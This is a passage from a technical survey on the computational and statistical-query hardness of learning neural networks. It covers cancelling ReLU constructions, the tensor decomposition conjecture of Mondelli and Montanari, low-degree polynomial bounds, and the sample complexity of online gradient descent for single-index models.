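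The entries of a moment tensor E[y·He_m(x)] are also correlational queries, up to scaling and truncating rare large values. The model therefore covers simultaneous diagonalisation, tensor power iteration and the fourth-moment loss of Ge and colleagues. It doesn't cover the exact algorithm of Bakshi and colleagues, which solves linear equations in the labels of individual examples.

### Why many uncorrelated targets are hard to tell apart

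Suppose the target is one of N functions, each with average square 1, and no two of them are correlated: E[fᵢ·fⱼ] = 0. For any query function q with average square at most 1, Bessel's inequality, which Zhao uses to explain these bounds, gives

Σᵢ E[q·fᵢ]² ≤ 1.

So at most 1/τ² targets have a correlation with q larger than τ in absolute value. Suppose the oracle answers 0 to every query. This answer is within the tolerance for all the other targets, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² targets, and the learner needs about Nτ² queries before only one is left. With a trillion targets and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about a million queries. The learner can't stop early and output a compromise, because the mean squared difference between two uncorrelated targets is 2, so no function has a mean squared error below ½ for both.

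The argument still works when the targets are slightly correlated. If any two targets have a correlation of at most γ, and the tolerance τ is larger than √γ, a query rules out fewer than 1/(τ² − γ) of them. The argument gives no bound for finer tolerances. The theorems therefore show that a learner needs either a great many queries or at least one query of very fine tolerance.

### Periodic targets

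To apply the argument, we need a large family of nearly uncorrelated networks. Early constructions used functions that oscillate rapidly. If w and v are perpendicular vectors of length 10 and x is a standard Gaussian, the average of cos(w·x)·cos(v·x) is e^(−100). The family can be large because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, studies targets ψ(w·x) with ψ periodic, under Gaussian and other smooth input distributions. He shows that the gradient of the squared loss carries almost no information about w unless the learner is already very close to w. The loss is flat nearly everywhere, even though it may have no bad local minima. A ReLU network can approximate such a target only if it has enough neurons, with suitable biases, to produce all the oscillations.

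In *On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks*, Song, Vempala and colleagues (2017) prove a lower bound for smaller networks. Their target functions apply a periodic wave to the sum of a hidden subset of the coordinates. A network can compute such a function with about s√d sigmoid neurons, up to logarithmic factors, where s is the steepness of the sigmoid. Doing even slightly better than the best constant prediction requires 2^Ω(d)/(λs²) queries, where a query can be any function of the input and label that changes with the label at a rate of at most λ. These queries aren't limited to correlational ones and include the gradients of all the usual losses. The bound holds for a wide range of input distributions.

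This bound assumes a tolerance that makes each answer only about as accurate as an average over s²d examples. As Goel and colleagues point out, it therefore can't rule out gradient descent with larger batches.

### Eight ReLUs that cancel

Two papers from 2020 prove bounds that hold for ordinary ReLU networks without biases and for any polynomial batch size. They rely on cancellation between neurons with coefficients of opposite sign. Here is an example with two inputs:

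f(x) = |x₁| − |(x₁ + x₂)/√2| + |x₂| − |(x₁ − x₂)/√2|.

Since |t| = σ(t) + σ(−t), this is a one-hidden-layer network of eight ReLUs. Their weight vectors are spaced 45 degrees apart, and their coefficients alternate between 1 and −1.

The moments of orders 1 and 3 vanish because f(−x) = f(x). At order 2, the two positive terms contribute the matrices wwᵀ for w = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), which add up to the identity. The two negative terms contribute

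- ½ times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1)
- ½ times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

These also add up to the identity, so the second moment is zero. The average of f is also zero, because two terms are added and two are subtracted, all with the same average.

At order 4 the terms don't fully cancel. In the signed sum of the tensors w^⊗4, the entry with indices 1111 is 1 − ¼ − ¼ = ½, and the entry 1122 is 0 − ¼ − ¼ = −½. Each absolute value consists of two ReLUs, so the sum is multiplied by 2c₄, or about −0.8, and the two entries of the moment are about −0.4 and 0.4. A learner that uses only moments up to order 3 can't distinguish this network from the zero function, although the average of f² is about 0.117.

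This is impossible when the coefficients are positive, because the diagonal entries of the second moment add up to c₂Σaᵢ, which is zero only if the network is zero.

### More lines, higher orders

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, generalise the example to L equally spaced lines through the origin, with L even:

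f(x) = Σ (−1)^j |x₁ cos(πj/L) + x₂ sin(πj/L)|, with j running from 0 to L − 1.

This network has 2L ReLUs. If we rotate the plane by 180/L degrees, each line moves onto the next one, which has the opposite sign, so f turns into −f. In polar coordinates, a polynomial of degree m is a sum of terms r^p·cos(nθ) and r^p·sin(nθ) with n at most m. Such a term can correlate with f only if the same rotation reverses its sign, which happens only when n is an odd multiple of L. Polynomials of degree below L therefore have no correlation with f. The lowest-degree term that correlates with f is r^L·cos(Lθ), so the first informative moment has order L.

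| Lines L | ReLUs | First informative order | Entries in that moment tensor for d = 100 | Average of f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 10⁴ | 0.727 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 10⁸ | 0.117 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 10¹² | 0.048 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 10¹⁶ | 0.027 |

The average of f² falls only as about 1.6/L², so tiny outputs alone don't make these networks hard to learn. Rescaling the output so that its average square is 1 requires coefficients that grow in proportion to L.

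An odd L doesn't work for ReLUs. With L = 3, the alternating sum of six ReLUs is the difference between the two equivalent three-neuron networks described earlier, so it is zero everywhere.

### Hiding the plane

So far the problem has only two inputs, and a learner could solve it by trying a fine grid of networks. To make it hard, Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues hide the plane in d dimensions. They pick two perpendicular unit vectors u and v and use the target f(u·x, v·x). Each choice of plane gives a different target with the same number of neurons.

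Two random planes in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Let s be the largest cosine between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other. The order-m parts of the two targets then have a correlation of at most s^m times their size. Neither target has parts of order below L, so the correlation between two targets of average square 1 is at most s^L. For s = 0.1, this bound is 0.0001 with four lines (L = 4) and 10^(−8) with eight.

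For any constant c between 0 and ½, there are 2^Ω(d^c) planes for which s never exceeds a constant times d^(c−1/2). The correlations are then at most d^(−Ω(L)), where L is about k/2 for a network with k neurons. The counting argument then shows that, for Gaussian inputs, a CSQ learner that reaches a sufficiently small constant error on every k-neuron ReLU network needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a query of tolerance d^(−Ω(k)). Simulating a query with that tolerance takes d^Ω(k) examples.

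The lower bound d^Ω(k) exceeds every polynomial in d if k grows with d, however slowly. For fixed k the bound is polynomial, and *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm that works for every fixed k. A later algorithm runs in time (dk/ε)^O(k), which matches the lower bound up to the constant in the exponent.

The same 2020 paper shows that mixed signs among the coefficients cause the difficulty. Its algorithm for positive coefficients finds the approximate span of the weight vectors from the second moment, then tries a grid of networks inside that span. A CSQ learner can carry out both steps, and the running time is polynomial in d for k up to about √(log d). CSQ learners can therefore learn networks of slowly growing width in polynomial time when the coefficients are positive, but not when their signs are mixed. Diakonikolas and colleagues'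 2026 algorithm has since extended the result for positive coefficients to every k.

### Exactly uncorrelated networks

Goel and colleagues use a different family. Each network in it is defined by a set S of p coordinates and has one neuron for each of the 2^p ways to assign signs to them. Each neuron's weights are its signs divided by √p, and its output coefficient is the product of the signs. For p = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the network is |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2, which is the two-line network above, rotated by 45 degrees.

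Flipping the sign of any input coordinate in S flips the sign of the output, and flipping any other coordinate changes nothing. If S and T are different sets of the same size, some coordinate belongs to S but not to T. Flipping it flips the sign of the product of the two networks' outputs but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so the average product is zero. The same argument holds for every input distribution that is symmetric under such flips.

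With d = 100 and p = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible sets, and each network has 1,024 neurons. If the outputs are scaled so that their average square is 1, a CSQ learner with tolerance 0.001 needs at least 17 million queries. In general, p = log₂ k, and by the theorem a learner with tolerance d^(−Θ(log k)) needs d^Ω(log k) queries. This bound is much weaker than d^Ω(k), but it still grows faster than any polynomial in d when k is polynomial in d.

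When the labels are +1 or −1, the paper's bound of d^Ω(log k) for its family of networks holds for all SQ learners, including gradient descent on any efficiently computable loss. Each label is random, and its average at x is the network's output squashed into the range from −1 to 1. Because y takes only two values, any query φ(x, y) equals a function of x alone plus y·(φ(x, 1) − φ(x, −1))/2. The first term ignores the labels and the second is correlational, so the lower bound for correlational queries extends to all queries.

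### Queries that use the label in other ways

With real-valued labels the two models really do differ, and the hidden-plane networks show how much. Scale the target to average square 1 and consider the matrix

E[y²·(xxᵀ − I)].

The query squares the label, so it isn't correlational. The matrix gives 0 in every direction perpendicular to the hidden plane. It gives 1 in every direction inside the plane, because y² is largest for inputs with a large component there. For every even L above 2, the matrix is therefore the projection onto the hidden plane. An SQ learner can estimate its d² entries, find the plane and solve the remaining two-dimensional problem. The theorem about CSQ learners is still correct, but its hard family is easy for a learner that may square the labels.

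Noise can rule out such shortcuts. In the agnostic setting, where the labels need not fit any network, *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* proves superpolynomial lower bounds against all SQ learners, even for a single neuron with any non-polynomial activation.

For clean labels, such bounds seemed to face a general obstacle. Suppose that two different targets in a finite family almost never give the same label to the same input. A single example then identifies the target. An SQ learner can exploit this with a query function that finds the i for which fᵢ(x) = y and outputs the first bit of i. The next query gets the second bit, and so on. For N targets this takes about log₂ N queries, at a tolerance of, say, ¼. Computing the query function may take very long, but SQ complexity does not include that time. Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes had observed that such a "cheating"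 algorithm exists, and many researchers concluded that full SQ bounds for real-valued networks needed noise.

In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) get around this with networks whose outputs often agree, starting from parity functions. A parity function on d bits returns 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset S are 1. Telling an unknown parity from random labels takes on the order of 2^d·τ² statistical queries.

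Parities can be moved to Gaussian inputs by treating the sign of each coordinate as a bit. The sign function jumps at zero and a ReLU network is continuous, so the first hidden layer approximates the sign, with errors only in a narrow band around zero. Other neurons in that layer detect coordinates in or near the band. The second hidden layer computes the parity and uses the detectors to suppress the output when a bit may be wrong, except in cases too rare to matter. Parity examples can be converted into examples of this network without knowing which bits the parity depends on, by attaching random Gaussian magnitudes to the bits and adjusting the labels to match. A learner for these networks would therefore give a learner for parities.

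The theorem covers networks of size polynomial in d, with two hidden layers and biases. For any α between 0 and 1, an SQ learner with tolerance τ ≥ 2^(−(log d)^(2−α)) needs on the order of 2^(2^((log d)^α))·τ² queries to reach a certain inverse-polynomial squared error. This number grows faster than any polynomial in d, and the allowed tolerances include every inverse polynomial.

In this construction the output is zero unless some coordinate lies close to the band, which is rare, so always predicting 0 already gives a small error. The theorem shows that achieving a still smaller error is hard. The hidden-plane bound is stronger in terms of accuracy, since it rules out even a constant error relative to the size of the target.

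### Learners and networks that escape the bounds

These constructions use specially chosen weights. For example, the 2L weight vectors of the hidden-plane network all lie in one plane, so they violate the linear independence that tensor decomposition needs. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the SQ and gradient bounds for specific input distributions don't extend to non-degenerate weights, or to weights with small random perturbations. The bounds therefore don't contradict the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues, which handles mixed signs when the weights are in general position.

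Song and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent as an SQ algorithm because each step averages over a batch. Goel and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, it isn't one, because it looks at examples individually. They cite a result by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that stochastic gradient descent on a suitably designed network can imitate any polynomial-time learner. An unconditional lower bound for all forms of stochastic gradient descent would therefore prove P ≠ NP. The SQ lower bounds are good evidence about training with large batches, where each step closely follows the true gradient, and weaker evidence about training on one example at a time.

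The standard example of an algorithm outside the SQ model is Gaussian elimination on parities. Suppose there are three bits, and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Write sⱼ = 1 if bit j belongs to the hidden subset and sⱼ = 0 otherwise. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives s₃ = 1, and then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. With 100 bits, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly. An SQ learner with tolerance 0.001 would need on the order of 10²⁴ queries for the same problem. It can't use elimination because the equations depend on the exact label of each example, which an average doesn't preserve. Elimination itself fails when a small fraction of the labels are wrong, because the equations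 become inconsistent and the task becomes learning parity with noise.

Gaussian elimination even learns the two-hidden-layer networks that Chen and colleagues build from parities. The learner keeps the examples whose labels reveal the parity, takes the signs of their inputs and solves the resulting linear equations. Chen and colleagues therefore call their bound "somewhat unconvincing". They give a second proof based on rounded linear equations modulo a larger number. Cryptographers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve such equations.

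## Hardness derived from decomposing random tensors

Statistical query bounds don't cover learners that use individual examples. Ruling out every polynomial-time learner requires an unproved assumption that some other problem is hard. Tensor decomposition is a natural choice because many learning algorithms depend on it. In *On the Connection Between Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks and Tensor Decomposition*, Mondelli and Montanari (2018) assume that no fast algorithm can decompose certain random tensors, and deduce that fast learners of a certain kind fail on certain networks. Their setting is otherwise mild, with Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, and random weights instead of the specially arranged weights in the statistical query constructions.

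### The conjecture and the theorem

The weight vectors w₁, …, wₖ are k Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, with their average subtracted from each and the results rescaled to length 1. The sum of the tensor powers wᵢ^⊗3 is an order-3 tensor T. Mondelli and Montanari conjecture that if k is at least d^(3/2+δ) for some fixed δ > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can recover even a rough approximation of a single weight vector from T.

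"Roughly" here means that the algorithm outputs k unit vectors, at least one of which has an inner product of at least ε, in absolute value, with some wᵢ. Here ε is a small constant that doesn't shrink as d grows. Unrelated unit vectors have inner products of about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. With k = 50,000 random guesses, there are 2.5 billion ways to pair a guess with a weight vector, but the largest inner product is only about 0.2. This maximum tends to zero as d grows, so random guessing fails in high dimensions.

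This assumption is stronger than assuming that full decomposition is hard. Mondelli and Montanari justify it by observing that, for all existing methods, finding one component is feasible exactly when finding all of them is.

The target network has k neurons with output coefficient 1 and a cubic activation:

f(x) = Σ σ(wᵢ·x), with σ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₃t³.

The theorem covers k between d^(3/2+δ) and d^(2−δ). If the conjecture is true, any polynomial-time learner that outputs a network of this form has a squared error of at least (1 − η) times the variance of f, where η tends to zero as d grows. Always predicting the average label gives an error equal to the variance, so the learner does essentially no better than ignoring the input. The bound holds even for a learner that can obtain exact averages over the input distribution, so more examples don't help. For d = 1,000, ignoring δ and constant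 factors, the hard range runs from about 31,600 to 1,000,000 neurons.

### Turning a tensor into training data

The proof shows that a successful learner would decompose the tensor. Suppose we have T but not the weight vectors. We can still label any input x exactly as the network would. The cubic part of the label comes straight from the tensor, because Σ(wᵢ·x)³ is the sum of T_abc·x_a·x_b·x_c over all a, b and c. The linear part requires the vector Σwᵢ, which we get by setting two indices of T equal and summing over them:

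Σ_a T_aab = Σᵢ |wᵢ|²·(wᵢ)_b = Σᵢ (wᵢ)_b.

The last step works because every wᵢ has length 1.

For example, the three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, (1, 0), (−½, 0.866) and (−½, −0.866), give a tensor whose only nonzero entries are T₁₁₁ = ¾ and the three entries with one index 1 and two indices 2, each equal to −¾. The cubic part of the label is therefore ¾x₁³ − (9/4)x₁x₂². At x = (1, 1) this is −1.5, which equals the sum of the three cubes, 1 + 0.05 − 2.55. The sum over equal indices is T₁₁₁ + T₂₂₁ = 0 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second, because the three unit vectors add up to zero.

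The activation has no t² term because that term would require the matrix Σwᵢwᵢᵀ, which can't be produced by summing over indices of an order-3 tensor. More generally, Mondelli and Montanari show that an order-ℓ tensor is enough to simulate any polynomial activation of degree at most ℓ whose powers all have the same parity as ℓ. With the tensors of orders ℓ and ℓ + 1, they can simulate any polynomial of degree up to ℓ + 1.

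To try to decompose a tensor, we would draw Gaussian inputs, label them in this way, run the learner and inspect the neurons of the network it outputs. If one of them resembles a true neuron, the conjecture is false. We still have to show that a network that predicts well must contain such a neuron.

### Why good predictions require the right neurons

This isn't true of every network, but random weights make it true in the range that the theorem covers.

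Take σ(t) = t³, and let the learned network have weight vectors ŵⱼ and third-order tensor T̂. The error formula that Ge and colleagues use then has only two terms:

9·|Σwᵢ − Σŵⱼ|² + 6·‖T − T̂‖².

To see when the second term is small, give every unit vector v a score s(v) = Σᵢ(wᵢ·v)³. Expanding the square gives

‖T − T̂‖² = ‖T‖² + ‖T̂‖² − 2Σⱼ s(ŵⱼ).

For random weights, ‖T‖² is close to k, so the variance of f is about 6k. A learned network can have a squared error well below that only if its neurons' average score is clearly above zero. A true weight vector has a score of about 1, nearly all of it from its inner product with itself. For a vector that resembles no single wᵢ, the score would have to come from the cubes of many small inner products.

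Mondelli and Montanari have to show that it can't. A simple argument is that the weights spread evenly over all directions, so the squares (wᵢ·v)² add up to about k/d. If no inner product exceeds ε, the score is then at most about ε·k/d. With d = 1,000, k = 50,000 and ε = 0.1, this allows a score of 5, which is useless when a correct neuron scores 1. Even for ε near 1/√d, the bound works only while k is well below d^(3/2), and the hard range begins at d^(3/2). They therefore use the randomness of the weights to prove that the score tends to zero for all such vectors at once, as long as k is much smaller than d²/(log d)².

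A rough calculation explains the limit of d². For a fixed direction v, the cubes have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of order √(k/d³). But the learner can choose v, and the number of substantially different directions is exponential in d. The total for the best direction is larger than for a typical one by a factor of about √d, so it is of order √k/d. This is negligible only if k is much smaller than d². Beyond that point, a neuron could improve the predictions without resembling any true neuron.

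The weights also stop being identifiable at about this width. For d = 1,000, a symmetric order-3 tensor has about 167 million distinct entries, and each unit vector has 999 free parameters. With more than about 167,000 neurons, there are more unknowns than equations, so the asymptotic theorem cannot cover the upper part of the nominal range.

The weights need centring because of the first term of the error formula. Without centring, Σwᵢ would have length about √k, and the linear part of f would have variance 9k out of a total of 15k. A learner could estimate this part from the first moment and remove 60 percent of the error without finding any neuron. Mondelli and Montanari give the extreme example of a purely linear activation, where setting every learned vector to the average of the true ones gives zero error. Subtracting the average in advance prevents this. For activations with a quadratic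 part, they prove the weaker result that a network without the right neurons does no better than the best quadratic function of the input.

### Algorithms that reach d^(3/2) and stop

The first evidence for the conjecture is that known algorithms have not done better. Many methods for random tensors search the unit sphere for the peaks of the score s(v), which lie near the weight vectors. As long as k is well below d², the score is clearly higher at these peaks than elsewhere, but finding them is difficult because s is a cubic function of many variables. The sum-of-squares method replaces such a problem with a sequence of increasingly large convex programs, each of which a computer can solve efficiently if it isn't too large.

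*Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms* (2015) used the sum-of-squares method to decompose random tensors with up to about d^(3/2) components, in slightly more than polynomial time. *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* (2015) gave a faster method that handled up to about d^(4/3) components, and in 2016 a sum-of-squares algorithm reached d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time. *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition* (2022) used simple linear algebra to handle the same number of components in time of about d^6.05, which left the limit at about d^(3/2), where it had been since 2015.

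Treating all the components except one as noise roughly explains where d^(3/2) comes from. The sum of those components has entries of size about √k/d^(3/2). If the entries were independent, this would be the problem of finding a single hidden direction in a noisy tensor, and known fast algorithms for that problem need noise entries smaller than about d^(−3/4). This gives k < d^(3/2). But the entries are not independent, so lower bounds for the noisy problem don't apply to decomposition.

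### What low-degree polynomials can and cannot do

*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gave the first average-case lower bound. The bound applies to algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials in the tensor's entries. Polynomials of degree about log d can imitate many practical methods, including those that compute leading eigenvectors.

In Wein's version of the problem, the components aⱼ have random entries of 1 and −1, and the first one has a slightly larger weight:

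T = (1 + δ)·a₁^⊗3 + a₂^⊗3 + … + a_k^⊗3.

The algorithm has to estimate a₁, which is singled out as the target because the components would otherwise be indistinguishable. If k grows as d^α with α below 3/2, some polynomial of degree proportional to log d estimates the entries of a₁ with an error that tends to zero. If α is above 3/2, every polynomial of degree up to d^c, for some constant c > 0, does essentially no better than always guessing zero. For tensors of order m, the threshold for k is d^(m/2).

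Wein explains why other standard techniques don't fit this problem. Statistical query bounds need independent samples, and here there is only one tensor. Sum-of-squares lower bounds show that certifying a property is hard, which doesn't imply that finding the components is hard. Most other arguments start by showing that it is hard to tell a structured tensor from pure noise, but a polynomial of degree 4 can do that for these tensors even when k is far above d^(3/2).

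Wein's bound doesn't establish Mondelli and Montanari's conjecture, partly because his tensors give a₁ a larger weight and theirs don't. Their conjecture also concerns exact tensors, while Wein regards his result as evidence of hardness only for noisy ones. In his setting, a₁ can be read off an exact tensor. If δ = 0.1, for example, every entry of T is a whole number plus or minus 0.1. An entry of 7.1 means that the corresponding entry of a₁^⊗3 is 1, and an entry of 6.9 means that it is −1. The entry with indices 1, 1 and b therefore gives the b-th coordinate of a₁. This method works for any k, and no low-degree polynomial can reproduce it, but moderate random noise in the entries makes it fail.

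The inference from low-degree polynomials to all polynomial-time algorithms has also become less secure. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) uses "low-degree conjecture" loosely for the belief that, in a certain class of problems, all polynomial-time algorithms fail whenever low-degree polynomials do. Samuel Hopkins had stated it precisely for the task of distinguishing structured data from random data. His version requires noise and a symmetry condition to exclude tricks like the one above.

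*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of the low-degree conjecture for slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) refuted the polynomial-time version. Mao constructs random graphs in which every small set of edges has exactly the same distribution as independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish them from truly random graphs. But a matrix built from products of the adjacency matrix's entries has lower rank than it would for a truly random graph, and Gaussian elimination detects this in time proportional to the size of the input, even after a little noise is added.

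Mao's graphs come from an error-correcting code and were designed so that polynomials can't detect their algebraic structure. This holds only for polynomials of degree up to a power of log n, where n is the number of vertices, whereas Wein's bound extends to degree d^c. So the counterexample doesn't suggest an algorithm for random tensors, but it does mean that a low-degree bound needs other supporting evidence, particularly for exact tensors, where algebraic methods are strongest.

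### Algebraic methods and the state of the conjecture in 2026

Algebraic methods have made progress on order-3 tensors, but for a different range of k. In *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) rearrange the tensor into a large matrix so that each component adds a fixed amount to the matrix's rank. If the matrix is large enough, its rank gives the number of components. In the simplest case, due to Volker Strassen, the matrix has 3d rows and each component adds 2 to the rank, so the method can count up to 3d/2 components. Larger matrices, indexed by p = 2, 3, ..., raise the limit to (2p + 1)/(p + 1) times d, which approaches 2d as p grows. Kothari and colleagues turn this into a full decomposition algorithm for generic components, meaning all choices except a set of measure zero.

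They also show that no rearrangement of this kind can go beyond 2d. A much broader family of methods, in which the matrix entries are polynomials of fixed degree in the tensor entries, can't go beyond a constant times d. This second result rules out only methods in which the ranks of the components add up.

The newest advance is a randomised algorithm by Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*. Joseph Kruskal showed in 1977 that a certain condition guarantees a unique decomposition, but nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for finding it, and a group of researchers had offered $100 for settling the question. Sivan's algorithm works under a weaker condition. For an order-3 tensor built from a single set of k vectors, every subset of s ≥ 2 vectors must have a rank r that satisfies 3r ≥ 2s + 2. Since the rank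 is at most d, k can be at most (3d − 2)/2.

| Condition on the components | Largest k for an order-3 tensor | For d = 1,000 | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly independent | d | 1,000 | Simultaneous diagonalisation |
| Lovitz-Petrov condition | (3d − 2)/2 | 1,499 | Sivan |
| Generic | Just under 2d | Just under 2,000 | Kothari and colleagues |
| Random | About d^(4/3) | 10,000 | *Fast spectral algorithms from sum-of-squares proofs* |
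| Random | About d^(3/2) | 31,600 | Ding and colleagues |

The conjecture therefore still stands as of late 2026. The new algorithms relax the conditions on the components, but they handle far fewer components than the methods for random tensors. Kothari and colleagues consider d^(3/2) components the likely limit for efficient algorithms in the random case. The evidence for this limit is reasonably good when the tensor is noisy, but for exact tensors it is mainly that no one has found a better algorithm in more than ten years.

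### Predicting without finding the neurons

Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem covers less than it might seem to. The limits below are deductions from its conditions, and Mondelli and Montanari do not state them.

The theorem applies only to learners that output a network of the target's form, with about as many neurons. But the target is a polynomial of degree 3 in the inputs, so it is a linear combination of products of up to three coordinates. For d = 1,000 there are about 168 million such products, counting the constant. Least squares can find their coefficients in time polynomial in d, for any k. With clean labels, about 168 million random examples determine the coefficients exactly, so the error is zero. With σ(t) = t³ and k = 50,000, a learner restricted to networks of the target's form would be stuck at an error of about 300,000.

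The polynomial is also a reasonable size. It has about 168 million coefficients, while a network with 31,600 neurons has 31.6 million weights and one with a million neurons has a billion. Above about 168,000 neurons, the network has more weights than the polynomial has coefficients.

The problem is difficult only when the learner must output a narrow network. If the learner may instead use about 167 million cubic neurons with random weight vectors and choose their output coefficients freely, these neurons can represent every function of the target's form, and least squares again finds the coefficients.

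Mondelli and Montanari omit this condition from their abstract, where they write that no polynomial-time learner can outperform the constant prediction. Taken literally, that is wrong, since least squares does so. Given the conjecture, the theorem does establish that proper learning and weight recovery are hard. Fitting the polynomial gives a learner f exactly, and therefore T, which is all the information the data contain. The learner still can't find the neurons, because the remaining obstacle is computational.

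### Activations that reveal higher moments

The cubic activation matters just as much, because a polynomial of degree 3 has no Hermite component above order 3. E[y·He_m(x)] is therefore zero for every m > 3, and the learner has to find the weights from a tensor of order 3. Known polynomial-time methods can decompose such a tensor only up to rank d^(3/2).

Higher-order tensors are easier to decompose at the same width. An order-4 tensor can be rearranged into a d² × d² matrix, to which each component contributes a rank-one term built from wᵢwᵢᵀ. On the order of d² matrices of the form wᵢwᵢᵀ can be linearly independent, and algorithms can recover them by searching their span for rank-one matrices. Kothari and colleagues report that this works for up to a constant times d² generic components. For order 5, Wein cites algorithms that also handle on the order of d² components, and the limit is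 at least as high for every larger order.

The argument that good predictions require the right neurons works only for widths k below d². When the activation has degree 4 or more and the weights are random, known algorithms can find the neurons from the highest moment up to that width, so no hard range remains. The hardness theorem for random weights therefore covers only cubic activations.

Mondelli and Montanari have a version for activations of higher degree, but it replaces the random weights with fixed ones that are nearly perpendicular and spread evenly over all directions. It covers k between roughly d and d/ε, where ε is the inner product that the learner is assumed unable to reach. It therefore assumes hardness for the worst arrangement of such vectors, and neither Wein's bound nor the track record of algorithms on random tensors is evidence for that assumption.

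The ReLU differs even more from the cubic, because its moments are nonzero at every even order. If we keep the same random weights and replace the cubic with a ReLU, the fourth moment is enough to find the weight vectors up to sign, and so to predict well, for k up to a constant times d².

The output coefficients are all 1 in both networks, but this restricts the cubic network less. When a₀ and a₂ are zero, −σ(w·x) equals σ(−w·x), so a cubic network with coefficients of mixed sign is the same as one with positive coefficients and some weight vectors reversed. Its third moment can therefore cancel even when every coefficient is positive. In a ReLU network with positive coefficients, the even moments can't cancel, and Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2026 algorithm learns such networks at any width, including every width at which cubic networks are conjectured to be hard to learn.

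## How many examples it takes to find one hidden direction

Mondelli and Montanari's networks are hard to learn even given the exact tensor, because it has too many components. If an exact tensor has only one component, its vector can be read off immediately. But a learner has to estimate the tensor from examples, and the noise in that estimate is a separate source of difficulty.

In the simplest case, the label y is g(w·x) plus noise, where x is Gaussian, w is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. Statisticians call this a single-index model. Here g can be one neuron's activation or, if we allow biases, the sum of many neurons that share the direction w. Once the learner has found w, fitting g is a one-dimensional problem, so almost all the difficulty is in finding w.

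### The first informative moment

For this target, the moment identity is E[y·He_m(x)] = c_m w^⊗m, with c_m = E[g(t)·He_m(t)]. A moment with c_m = 0 contains no information about w. The information exponent s is the smallest m ≥ 1 for which c_m is not zero. It is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for the absolute value |t| and 3 for the Hermite polynomial t³ − 3t. Small changes to g can change s substantially. For example, dropping the −3t term from the Hermite polynomial lowers s from 3 to 1.

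Averaging over M examples estimates the order-s moment with an error of about 1/√M in each entry, so the learner has to find w from a noisy multiple of w^⊗s. *A statistical model for tensor PCA* (Montanari and Richard, 2014) studies this problem with Gaussian noise. In its model, the noise entries have size about 1/√d and w^⊗s is multiplied by a signal strength β. Rescaling the learner's estimate so that its noise also has size 1/√d gives β of about √(M/d), so a method that needs signal strength β needs about dβ² examples.

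With unlimited computation, the learner can try every direction v and keep the one that best matches the tensor. The number of substantially different directions is exponential in d, and the largest noise among them is about √(d/M), so about d examples are enough. An efficient learner can instead unfold the tensor into a matrix. For s = 4 the matrix has d² rows, and noise with entries of size 1/√M has a norm of about 2d/√M, so the signal stands out once M exceeds a multiple of d². Power iteration needs more examples if it starts from a random vector.

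| Method | Signal strength β | Examples | d = 10,000, s = 3 | d = 10,000, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | Constant | d | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| Unfolding | d^((s−2)/4) | d^(s/2) | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Power iteration, random start | d^((s−2)/2) | d^(s−1) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and Montanari and Richard derived some of the thresholds only heuristically. The comparison with Gaussian noise is also imperfect, because the errors in a moment tensor are correlated and have heavy tails. Later proofs confirm the rate d^(s/2) for the learning problem, but for modified algorithms.

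### Why online gradient descent starts slowly

Online gradient descent takes one step per example and never reuses an example. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent s to explain how many examples it needs to find the hidden direction. They proved that for s ≥ 3 online gradient descent needs about d^(s−1) examples, the same as power iteration from a random start.

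Let m be the inner product of the current guess with w. At a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. Near m = 0, the slope of the average loss is proportional to m^(s−1), so it is about 10⁻⁴ for s = 3 and 10⁻⁶ for s = 4. Suppose each step moves m by η·m^(s−1) on average, plus a random error of size η. Doubling m from its starting value then takes about m^(2−s)/η steps. Over M steps, the random errors add up to about η√M, which must stay below m. Together, these two conditions require M to be at least m^(2−2s), which equals d^(s−1) when m = 1/√d.

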